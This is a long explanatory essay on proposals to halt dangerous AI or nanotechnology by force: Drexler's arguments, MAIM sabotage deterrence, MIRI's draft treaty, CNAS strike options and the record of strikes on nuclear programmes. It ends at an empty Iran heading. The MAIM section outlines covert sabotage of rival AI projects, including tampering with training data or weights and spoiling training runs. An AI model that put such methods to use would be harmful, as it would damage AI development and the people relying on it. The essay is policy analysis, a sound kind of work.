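# Halting dangerous AI or nanotechnology by military conquest

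## Drexler's argument against stopping technology by conquest

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a future technology that would build things atom by atom, and made the word "nanotechnology" widely known. Most of the book is about what this technology could do for medicine, industry and space travel. Chapters 11 and 12 are about how it and advanced artificial intelligence could go wrong, and what people might do about that. Drexler spends about 150 words rejecting one option, in which a single power would defeat the others in war, occupy them and shut down the dangerous research.

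Rapid progress in AI has revived the question, because any worldwide limit on AI raises the problem of what to do about a state that refuses to accept it. A halt is a worldwide stop, for a fixed period or permanently, to research and development that leads towards a named dangerous capability. Conquest means defeating a state, removing its government's power to resist and controlling its territory. It does not include sabotage, blockades or air strikes that leave the government in charge.

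### What Drexler feared

An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures by placing atoms or molecules according to a program. A replicating assembler can also copy itself, which makes it dangerous. For illustration, if each machine made one copy a day, a single machine would become about a billion in thirty days. In chapter 11, Drexler imagined replicating artificial "bacteria" that could out-compete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in the field called this the "gray goo" problem.

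In a 1990 afterword, Drexler shifted his emphasis from accidents to abuse, which he now considered the enormous problem. He wrote that nobody has much reason to build a replicator that could survive in the wild, just as carmakers have little reason to build a car that can refuel itself from tree sap. The shift matters a good deal for a halt because careful engineering can deal with accidents, but stopping abuse means finding people who are trying to hide.

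Drexler worried most about abuse by states. A government that developed assemblers first could produce vast quantities of weapons almost at once. Nuclear bombs can only destroy, but he thought molecular machines and AI could "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world". He expected AI systems to out-think whole societies, and those that could build better AI systems to set off explosive growth in capability. Such AI is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

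By late 2026, AI has advanced far in this direction. The best systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. Nobody has yet shown a system that is far better than people at nearly everything.

Assemblers are much further off. The current state of the art comes from Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they placed carbon atoms two at a time on hydrogen-coated silicon at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. They knocked hydrogen atoms off at chosen spots, then brought each bare spot up against a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms. When they pulled the two apart, the pair stayed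 on the silicon. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. A smaller pattern of eight atoms took four transfers, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70 percent chance of getting the whole pattern right.

Blue, Morin and colleagues, at the same company, designed a tool molecule that pulls single silicon atoms out of a surface (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). It worked in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. This is impressive control over matter, but chemists make the tool molecules, a laboratory microscope does the positioning, and the apparatus cannot make another one.

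AI may speed progress toward manufacturing with atomic precision, as Drexler expected. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. Researchers still dispute whether such manufacturing is feasible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, noted that some researchers doubt it, but also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that the principle works. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler did not expect factories of this kind within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, still calls them a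 long-term goal. So the two technologies that Drexler treated as a pair have not advanced together, and a power that went to war in 2026 to stop dangerous research would be fighting over AI.

### The options he rejected before conquest

In Chapter 12, Drexler considers measures in order of severity, starting with researchers refusing to do dangerous work. He does not object to this as a personal choice, but he argues that others will continue the work.

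Campaigners could instead press for laws against the research in their own city, country or alliance. Drexler thinks this would be worse than useless. Such a movement can win only where the people hold power, so the most it could achieve is to hand the lead to a more repressive state. He sees a better case for unilateral nuclear disarmament, because an enemy can use nuclear weapons to destroy a country but not to rule it, so the inhabitants can still resist. Against an enemy with assemblers and advanced AI, he expects resistance to fail, even from "a nation of Gandhis". He also thinks that a lag of a single day could be fatal once such machines exist, whereas in the past countries fell years behind and still kept a rough military balance.

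A worldwide ban by treaty would avoid this objection, since nobody would gain the lead. It would depend on verification, which means checking for forbidden work well enough to satisfy rivals. Drexler thought such a ban might have a chance for nuclear weapons, and gave two reasons why nanotechnology and AI are harder.

One difficulty is that there is no natural line between permitted and banned research. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets work on them apart from other laboratory work. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and stopping at any step would mean giving up medical, military and economic benefits. Negotiators can agree on an arbitrary line, as they do in many treaties, but every government would have an interest in moving it, and none could point to a natural boundary to settle the dispute.

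The other reason is that inspectors would have nothing large to look for. Reactors and weapons systems are big, so inspectors who miss something will probably miss only a small force. Drexler pointed out that dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, and asked how anyone could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually "some hacker in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough. He concluded that enforcing a worldwide ban is "almost impossible".

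The "almost" matters. Later in the same chapter, Drexler says verification would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and in detail, a relationship as close as the most thorough cooperation imaginable. He uses this to argue that rivals might as well develop the technology together. It also shows that his objection to a treaty is partly political, since inspectors could learn a great deal about the laboratories they were allowed to enter, if hostile governments would let them in. Undeclared laboratories would remain a problem however friendly the governments became.

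### Global suppression by force

If rivals will not open their laboratories, a strong enough power might open them by force. This is the thought that Drexler takes up under the heading "Global Suppression by Force". His reply is compressed, and it is easier to assess when written out as premises:

1. Nobody can verify an agreement to halt the research, so a peaceful ban will not work.
2. For the same reason, military pressure without occupation will not work either. The halt requires conquest.
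3. Some of the states to conquer are hostile and have nuclear weapons, so the attempt is unsafe.
4. The conqueror, by then a major technological power with a proven willingness to use force, may not stop its own research.
5. Even a conqueror that did stop might not keep up an unending watch over the whole world.
6. If the conqueror fails in either respect, the danger will emerge in secret, in a world that has also stopped open work on active shields (his name for automated defences that cannot be used to attack). The likely result is disaster.

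The second premise matters because a threat works when the power making it can tell whether the other side has complied. If a rival promises to close a programme and the threatening power cannot check, it has no good reason to call off the threat and cannot reliably know what to bomb. Of the problems raised in the discussion of treaties, only inspection also applies to conquest. A conqueror can decree which research is forbidden, however arbitrarily, but still has to find it.

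In a note to the chapter, Drexler grants that it is possible in principle to occupy only a country's laboratories and leave the rest of it alone, but says this would need "a degree of coercion roughly equivalent to conquest". That seems right for a hostile state with a working army. Its government would presumably expel the occupiers if it could, and removing its ability to do so is most of what conquest involves.

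The argument has two parts, and each can stand without the other. Premises 2 and 3 concern the danger of attempting conquest, and premises 4 to 6 concern the danger of the aftermath. If a country could disarm and occupy every rival without a nuclear explosion, premise 3 would fail, but the aftermath would be just as dangerous because the conqueror would have to watch the whole world and nobody could make it stop its own work. If the conqueror were a government certain to close its own laboratories and never tire of watching everyone else's, the aftermath would no longer be a problem, but that government would still have to invade countries with nuclear missiles.

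A defender of conquest therefore has to answer the objections to both the attempt and its aftermath. For the attempt, it would be enough to show that occupying nuclear-armed states can be made safe. (Showing that strikes or sabotage would work would also remove the need for an invasion, but it would defend a different policy.) The aftermath is harder to defend, because premises 4 and 5 describe separate ways to fail, and either one is enough. The defender must show both that the conqueror will restrain itself and that it will keep watch successfully, or else dispute premise 6 by explaining why a lapse would be survivable.

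The argument is weaker against a temporary halt, because most of premise 5's force comes from the word "unending". A power holding back research for only ten years, while somebody finished a defence or a safer design, would need much less surveillance, though it would have to fight the same war first. Drexler ruled out suppression as a permanent answer, but he wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people were ready for them, and thought activist pressure would be essential to it.

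### What is merely asserted, and what is dated

Drexler gives very little support for some of these premises. He calls the occupation of nuclear-armed powers "hardly a safe policy" but does not estimate how likely a nuclear war would be or how it would compare with the danger it was meant to remove. He puts premises 4 and 5 as rhetorical questions. He comes closest to arguing for the fifth in chapter 11, where he says that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely. He thinks that policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the development it was meant to stop. Even then, he doubts that people would "maintain perfect vigilance forever". These suspicions are reasonable, but he offers no evidence to persuade readers who do not already share them.

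A later book, *Unbounding the Future*, develops Premise 6 more fully in a chapter that appears online as the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* (Drexler helped to found the institute). The chapter includes a scenario in which the first crude assemblers already exist when public opinion in the democracies turns against nanotechnology over a few years. By the time legislators pass laws to suppress it, the research has advanced further. The laws end only the open work. Governments cannot be sure what other governments are doing, so they set up secret programmes, and small groups of extremists start their own projects. Years later, something destructive escapes into a world that has made no preparations. The scenario shows how suppression could leave people worse off, but it is fiction, and its writers hoped it would turn out to be absurd. It also concerns laws that nobody enforces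 abroad, whereas secret projects would be harder to hide from a conqueror with troops in every capital.

The biggest gap in the argument is probably that it doesn't compare conquest with the alternatives. Conquest could be very dangerous and still be less dangerous than the other options. Drexler could dismiss it because he believed he had a better option in active shields, to which he said no one had suggested a plausible alternative. Someone who thought the shields unlikely to work could accept all six premises and still prefer conquest, as a bad chance is better than none. Drexler also did not reject domination as such. He expected the leading force, his name for whichever state or alliance reaches the technology first, to use its advantage to keep others from catching up.

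Drexler wrote for citizens of "the cooperating democracies", which he took to lead the world in software and biotechnology, and the hostile power he had in mind was the Soviet Union. The six premises also apply outside this Cold War setting, to any state trying to conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons and will not submit.

Changes in the technical picture bear more directly on premise 1. In a letter for the twentieth-anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that there is no need to build tiny self-replicating machines, and that desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. Inspectors would find these factories more easily than microscopic machines. The gain is modest, however, since by his estimate a ten-kilogram factory could produce ten kilograms of goods in a few hours, and he told Open Philanthropy that those goods could include the parts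 for another factory. A desktop factory would also still be much easier to hide than a reactor.

The change is larger for AI. Drexler pictured a lone programmer and intangible software, but the strongest models of 2026 are trained in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. So for now, AI does depend on something like a nuclear reactor, a large facility that inspectors can find, which Drexler thought it lacked. But a thief can copy a finished model's files, and more efficient training methods would shrink the buildings that inspectors have to look for. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for AI today than when Drexler wrote in 1986, and how long that lasts depends on how much hardware dangerous AI needs.

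## Conquest, targeted strikes and sabotage compared

Drexler's second premise was that military pressure without occupation would fail, as a treaty would, because nobody could check the result. Hardly anyone in the current AI debate proposes conquest. Current proposals to use force involve sabotage, cyberattack, blockade or strikes, all of which leave the target's government in control of its territory.

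The proposals differ in purpose as well as in the amount of force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to work out how it might stop China from reaching human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research organisation, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that, unlike the other two proposals, seeks a worldwide halt. Its members could attack projects to build superintelligence anywhere in the world.

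| | Who acts | Against whom | Aim | What is left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | One power or alliance | Every state that refuses a halt | Closing all dangerous research | A country under foreign control |
| MAIM | Any state that feels threatened | A rival making a bid for dominance | Spoiling that bid | The rival's government, army and ordinary AI industry |
| Draft treaty, Article XII | Member states | Anyone building superintelligence | Enforcing a worldwide halt | The government, without the forbidden hardware |
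| Options raised by Stokes | The United States | China | Preventing a Chinese lead | The Chinese government and the American AI programme |

### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM stands for mutual assured AI malfunction. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all the others, so its rivals would try to prevent this by damaging its large AI projects, which are fairly easy to damage. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

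Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the argument as a forecast of what frightened governments will do, and restates it as three claims leading to two conclusions. This reading is useful because someone might agree that states will end up attacking each other's data centres and still think it unwise to encourage such attacks.

The attacks form an escalation ladder. A state starts by spying on the rival's project to learn what to hit. It may then try covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or hackers could quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks come next, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it. The state could then strike the data centres with bombs and missiles, though Hendrycks,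 Schmidt and Wang think states will probably not need to. At the top of the ladder, states threaten targets unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes an ordinary confrontation between great powers.

The later essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons to expect such attacks to succeed. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

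The record of cyberattacks is less encouraging. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, points out that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and have rarely achieved broad, lasting results. Sulmeyer wrote the paper because AI agents may soon change this. Until they do, a government that relies on cyberattacks may be pushed towards conquest.

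Hendrycks and Khoja want states to reduce the danger by talking to each other. Governments would explain which activities would provoke which response, avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panic, and gradually let each other verify what they are doing. The simplest version needs no treaty, but it oddly requires a state to leave its most valuable laboratories open to attack. The guards and locked-down networks that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out thieves, so a government worried about criminals stealing a dangerous model has good reason to install them.

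### Whether the threat would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, criticised the scheme in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They worried, among other things, that a state might attack too early because its spies had misjudged a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold added that AI capabilities can jump without much outward sign. Satellite images can show a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are running a shopping website or an AI that is designing its successor.

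Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real, but argue that they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a forecast, but whether it also defends MAIM as advice depends on what governments would otherwise do. If they would attack anyway, agreed rules can only help. If most of them would have hesitated, a doctrine of preparing attacks could bring about the conflict it describes. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney lean towards the second possibility, doubting that states have the foresight to take aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. They are surely right about the preparations, but that leaves open whether a president would order the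 attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development carried out by AI systems with no human involvement, as the red line that should trigger intervention. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, objected that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines once they could monitor each other better.

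The speed of recursion may matter less than how a company reaches it. A company that already leaves much of its research to AI could hand over the rest gradually, with no clear point at which a foreign government would say that humans had stopped being involved. This is Drexler's old problem of having no natural place to draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja are not worried by vagueness, because American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country, which isn't true of the last human researcher leaving the loop.

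A different objection from the RAND researchers concerns incentives. They argued that giving up an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having rivals destroy it, since the state loses the programme either way. Deterrence only works if the forbidden act leaves a state worse off than abstaining would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 100 and believes rivals have an 80 percent chance of wrecking its project. The remaining 20 percent chance is worth 20, so if sabotage takes away only the project, the government should race, leaving aside the money already spent. To deter it, sabotage would have to do more than 25 in additional harm, because an 80 percent chance of that harm would outweigh the 20.

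Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the extra penalty could come from further escalation and from the money the racing state must spend protecting its project. They also say MAIM can succeed without deterring anyone. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment, whereas sabotage disables the project itself, so a rival who ignores the threat still ends up without superintelligence.

The second reply is the better one, though it turns deterrence into a standing campaign of sabotage, which has to succeed every time.

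The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercion comes from the state trying to dominate everyone else. They add that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. But both governments can think this way at once, each seeing its own project as insurance and the other's as a bid for domination.

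Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing on secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney argued that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. Elsewhere in the essay, however, they want early, mild attacks to signal that the victim has crossed a line. For that to work, the victim must know who attacked it. Otherwise, it may take the damage for an accident or blame the wrong country.

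### Strikes under a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would have an international body set limits on AI training and monitor compliance. Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions" against it, even if it never signed the treaty. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force.

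The draft makes such action a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and they must stop once the threat has gone. Other members agree not to retaliate. The draft also rules out annexation and permanent occupation, so the action it allows falls short of conquest. Temporary occupation is harder to exclude, since soldiers sent to seize chips from a defended building may have to hold the surrounding area for a while.

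The idea goes back to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), a TIME article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for an international ban on large training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Article XII adds procedure and limits but rests on the same judgement that war is terrible, but superintelligence built too early would kill everyone. A reader who puts the danger from superintelligence at a few percent, or who doubts that strikes would reduce it much, will weigh the risks very differently.

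Under existing law, most of these attacks would be hard to justify. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other's territory or political independence. Spying falls outside that rule, and lawyers judge a cyberattack mainly by the damage it does. Article 42 lets the Security Council authorise military action, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model fits neither description easily. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. A government could try to make that case for bombing one data centre, but could hardly make it for taking over a country to close one. States that sign a treaty may be able to consent in advance to some enforcement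 on their own soil, but they cannot consent on behalf of a state that stays out.

### Plans for stopping China

The proposal closest to actual military planning appears in Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, does not predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is close or already here and asks how the United States and China would behave.

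The report's summary has nine recommendations and does not mention strikes. One recommendation is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might step in to keep China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. A third is to set up diplomatic channels with China about AI.

The information on strikes comes from press accounts of the full report and of an online event on 3 September. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also quotes the remark "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." In a French account, *Un ancien responsable de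 l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a hostile article on a Chinese-language news site in Canada, the options included preventive strikes before China had AGI. At the event, it reports, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The word "consider" in the headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is accurate, because Stokes asked the government to study strikes and did not recommend launching any. 华侨网 concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy.

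The same article quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who thought that attacking data centres over their possible future use would be extremely reckless and could start a war between nuclear powers. China also could not avoid an attack by holding back, because it could not tell which of its projects would lead the US to bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they dismiss "AGI" as too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations.

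Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for striking early. According to CNAS, AGI may emerge gradually, without anyone being able to observe when it arrives. Beijing is giving it higher priority, but Chinese AI developers do not pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does. A state that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work. On that view, a government that struck early would risk war over an advantage whose timing it might misjudge, that its rival might not be seeking, and that might be manageable.

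An American strike of this sort would remove the Chinese programme but leave the American one running. This would not achieve the aim of someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands, and it might make things worse if the American programme then sped up to get ahead of Chinese retaliation.

Data centres have already become targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps sent attack drones against Amazon data centres, hitting two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres in military history. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive, reaching from banking to consumer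 services. Iran was retaliating and had no interest in halting AI research, but the attack is relevant to the other proposals because it shows that fairly cheap weapons can get through to a data centre and that the people who suffer may be customers of a bank that rents computers there.

### Restraint without threats

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that force is not the only way to stop a race to superintelligence. In their view, governments that understood superintelligence would mostly want to avoid building it, because a race risks war with a frightened rival and loss of control over the result. They keep racing because each is unsure what the other will do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back provided that the other does too. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does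 best by cheating whatever the other does.

Made-up values illustrate the difference. Suppose a government values restraint on both sides at 10, racing alone at 6, a race on both sides at 4, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If it becomes convinced that whoever builds superintelligence will probably lose control of it, it might value racing alone at only 2 and a two-sided race at 1. The required confidence then falls to about 11 percent. Governments this well informed would need little enforcement, and inspectors would mainly reassure them.

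Trust can make holding back the better choice only if the government ranks restraint above victory. A government that expects to control its superintelligence might value racing alone at 12, and then no amount of trust would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. The disagreement over threats is therefore partly about what leaders believe, or could come to believe, about losing control.

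Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, favours mutual restraint, in which rivals limit themselves in return for limits on the other side. RAND's "Rideout" strategy also avoids attacking a rival's projects. The name comes from nuclear planning, where a country "rides out" a strike by absorbing it before responding. Applied to AI, it means withstanding a rival's lead instead of going to war to prevent it. This looks sensible if AGI gives a country power only slowly, as Stokes thinks it might. It looks much worse if superintelligence could quickly disable a country's nuclear forces, because the country would lose the means to withstand its rival's lead. The strategy also doesn't help against a system that has escaped its makers' control.

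The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit that September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

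The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

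None of these announcements limits what either country may train, allows inspections of data centres or mentions sabotage. The incident channel could still be useful, for example if a large Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason. Beijing could ask whether the Americans had caused the failure, though it would have to judge whether the answer was true.

### Strikes repeated every year

A single attack is easy to distinguish from conquest, but repeated attacks can be harder to tell apart from it. Suppose a coalition bombs a country's largest data centres and returns every year to bomb the ones the country has rebuilt. The government still collects taxes, runs the police and appoints the judges, but it has lost the power to decide whether anyone on its territory may build advanced AI.

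Iraq was in a similar position after the 1991 Gulf War. Until 2003, American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of the country, shot at air defences that threatened them, and kept Iraqi aircraft out. Saddam Hussein still ruled most of Iraq, though Kurdish parties governed an area in the north. Few people would say that the coalition had conquered Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

By the same standard, yearly strikes on data centres would not amount to conquest, because the attackers would not control the territory. They would have taken away much of the government's power to resist, since they could hardly return every year if it rebuilt its air defences. But in some ways they would be worse off than a conqueror. Drexler thought no conqueror could keep watch forever, and the attackers would have to do so without inspectors on the ground, finding each new laboratory from outside.

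Repeated air strikes against a country with nuclear weapons might not last long, because they could start a nuclear war. If each year's strikes carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, and the years were independent, the chance over twenty years would be about 33 percent. The coalition could lower the yearly risk by destroying the country's missiles first, or by putting troops in its laboratories so that the bombing could stop. But either step would bring the coalition close to the war it had chosen air strikes to avoid.

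## Whether bombing can stop research without occupation

Nuclear programmes are the best test of Drexler's claim that force without occupation would fail. Governments have attacked them since 1942, and inspectors have sometimes gone in afterwards to see what remained.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Physically, the raid was about as successful as an air strike can be, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

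The raid did much less to stop Iraq from seeking a bomb. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it. The Iraqis had wanted the reactor mainly for practice, in case they later obtained one better suited to making plutonium. After losing it, they turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower. They ran the new programme very inefficiently, but ten years later they were close to being able to build a weapon.

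Defenders of the raid on Osirak can reply that Saddam Hussein might have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, and that the slower route he took after the raid kept him from getting one before the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody can know whether they are right, but the raid clearly made Iraq's nuclear work harder to monitor. International inspectors had access to Osirak but not to the secret programme that followed.

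Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with one imported reactor may decide that starting again would cost too much, and may struggle to find a supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and has powerful people whose careers depend on rebuilding. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to prove it. If it is right, the United States and China would be among the worst targets for a bombing campaign against AI research, since both already know how to build advanced models.

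### The wider record

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

There is little evidence for the better result in peacetime, because Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and Israel's destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Osirak strike backfired in the long run. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but the civil war that began there four years later may be part of the reason. Both countries' programs also depended on one main facility and on foreign help, which made them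 unusually easy to set back.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful strikes came well before the target was close to having a weapon. Such early strikes are the hardest to justify under international law. A government that wanted to halt AI research by bombing would face the same problem, because it would do best to attack while the danger was still distant, when it would have the least evidence to show anyone else.

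*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines statistically what leads governments to attack at all, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states struck a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to hold them back. They were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use its weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This is some evidence that governments would not be too timid to sabotage a rival's AI programme, though the countries attacked in the study did not yet have the bomb.

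### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies had almost complete control of the air over Iraq but failed to destroy its weapons programmes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*, which describes a Pentagon-sponsored study, UN inspectors later found many of the facilities only slightly damaged. The planners had apparently not known that some of them existed. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, also concluded that intelligence agencies had not identified all the nuclear, biological and chemical sites.

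UN inspections stopped Iraq's nuclear programme after bombing had failed to. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters (2004) that Saddam ended the programme in 1991 but at first tried to hide that it had ever existed. Aggressive inspections forced him to admit to it and to destroy or hand over parts of it. His government then tried to preserve the expertise by moving nuclear scientists into related jobs, stopping them from leaving the country and later giving them large pay rises. Two scientists who had worked on enrichment kept documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, in the hope of starting again. The expertise decayed anyway, and the investigators found no concerted attempt to restart the programme.

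Iraq after 1991 is the best counterexample to Drexler's second premise. The coalition did not occupy the country and Saddam's government stayed in power, but the nuclear programme stopped and did not resume for twelve years. Bombing alone did not achieve this, because Iraq had also lost a war, was under severe sanctions that Saddam badly wanted to end, and had foreign inspectors in its laboratories for most of the 1990s. The halt required outsiders on the ground, but they could be inspectors rather than an occupying army.

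After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq accelerated its missile programmes and began designing missiles with ranges that the UN had forbidden, but it did not restart its nuclear programme. Foreign governments could not reliably tell which programmes were active. As the Arms Control Association recounts, the Bush administration said before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and about two weeks before the invasion Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived programme, and there was none. Charles Duelfer, who ran the Iraq Survey Group, said that American analysts had lacked "ground truth" because they had few sources inside Iraq (PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD*, 2004).

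Because they knew too little about Iraq's nuclear activities, the Americans missed some sites in 1991 and invaded in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that did not exist. Drexler worried mainly about missed sites, but false alarms matter just as much to anyone who wants to impose a halt by force. An attacker who cannot confirm that a rival has complied may occupy a country that has already stopped its research.

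The halt might not have lasted if sanctions had ended. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once they were gone, and that by the end of 1999 he was close to escaping them in practice.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

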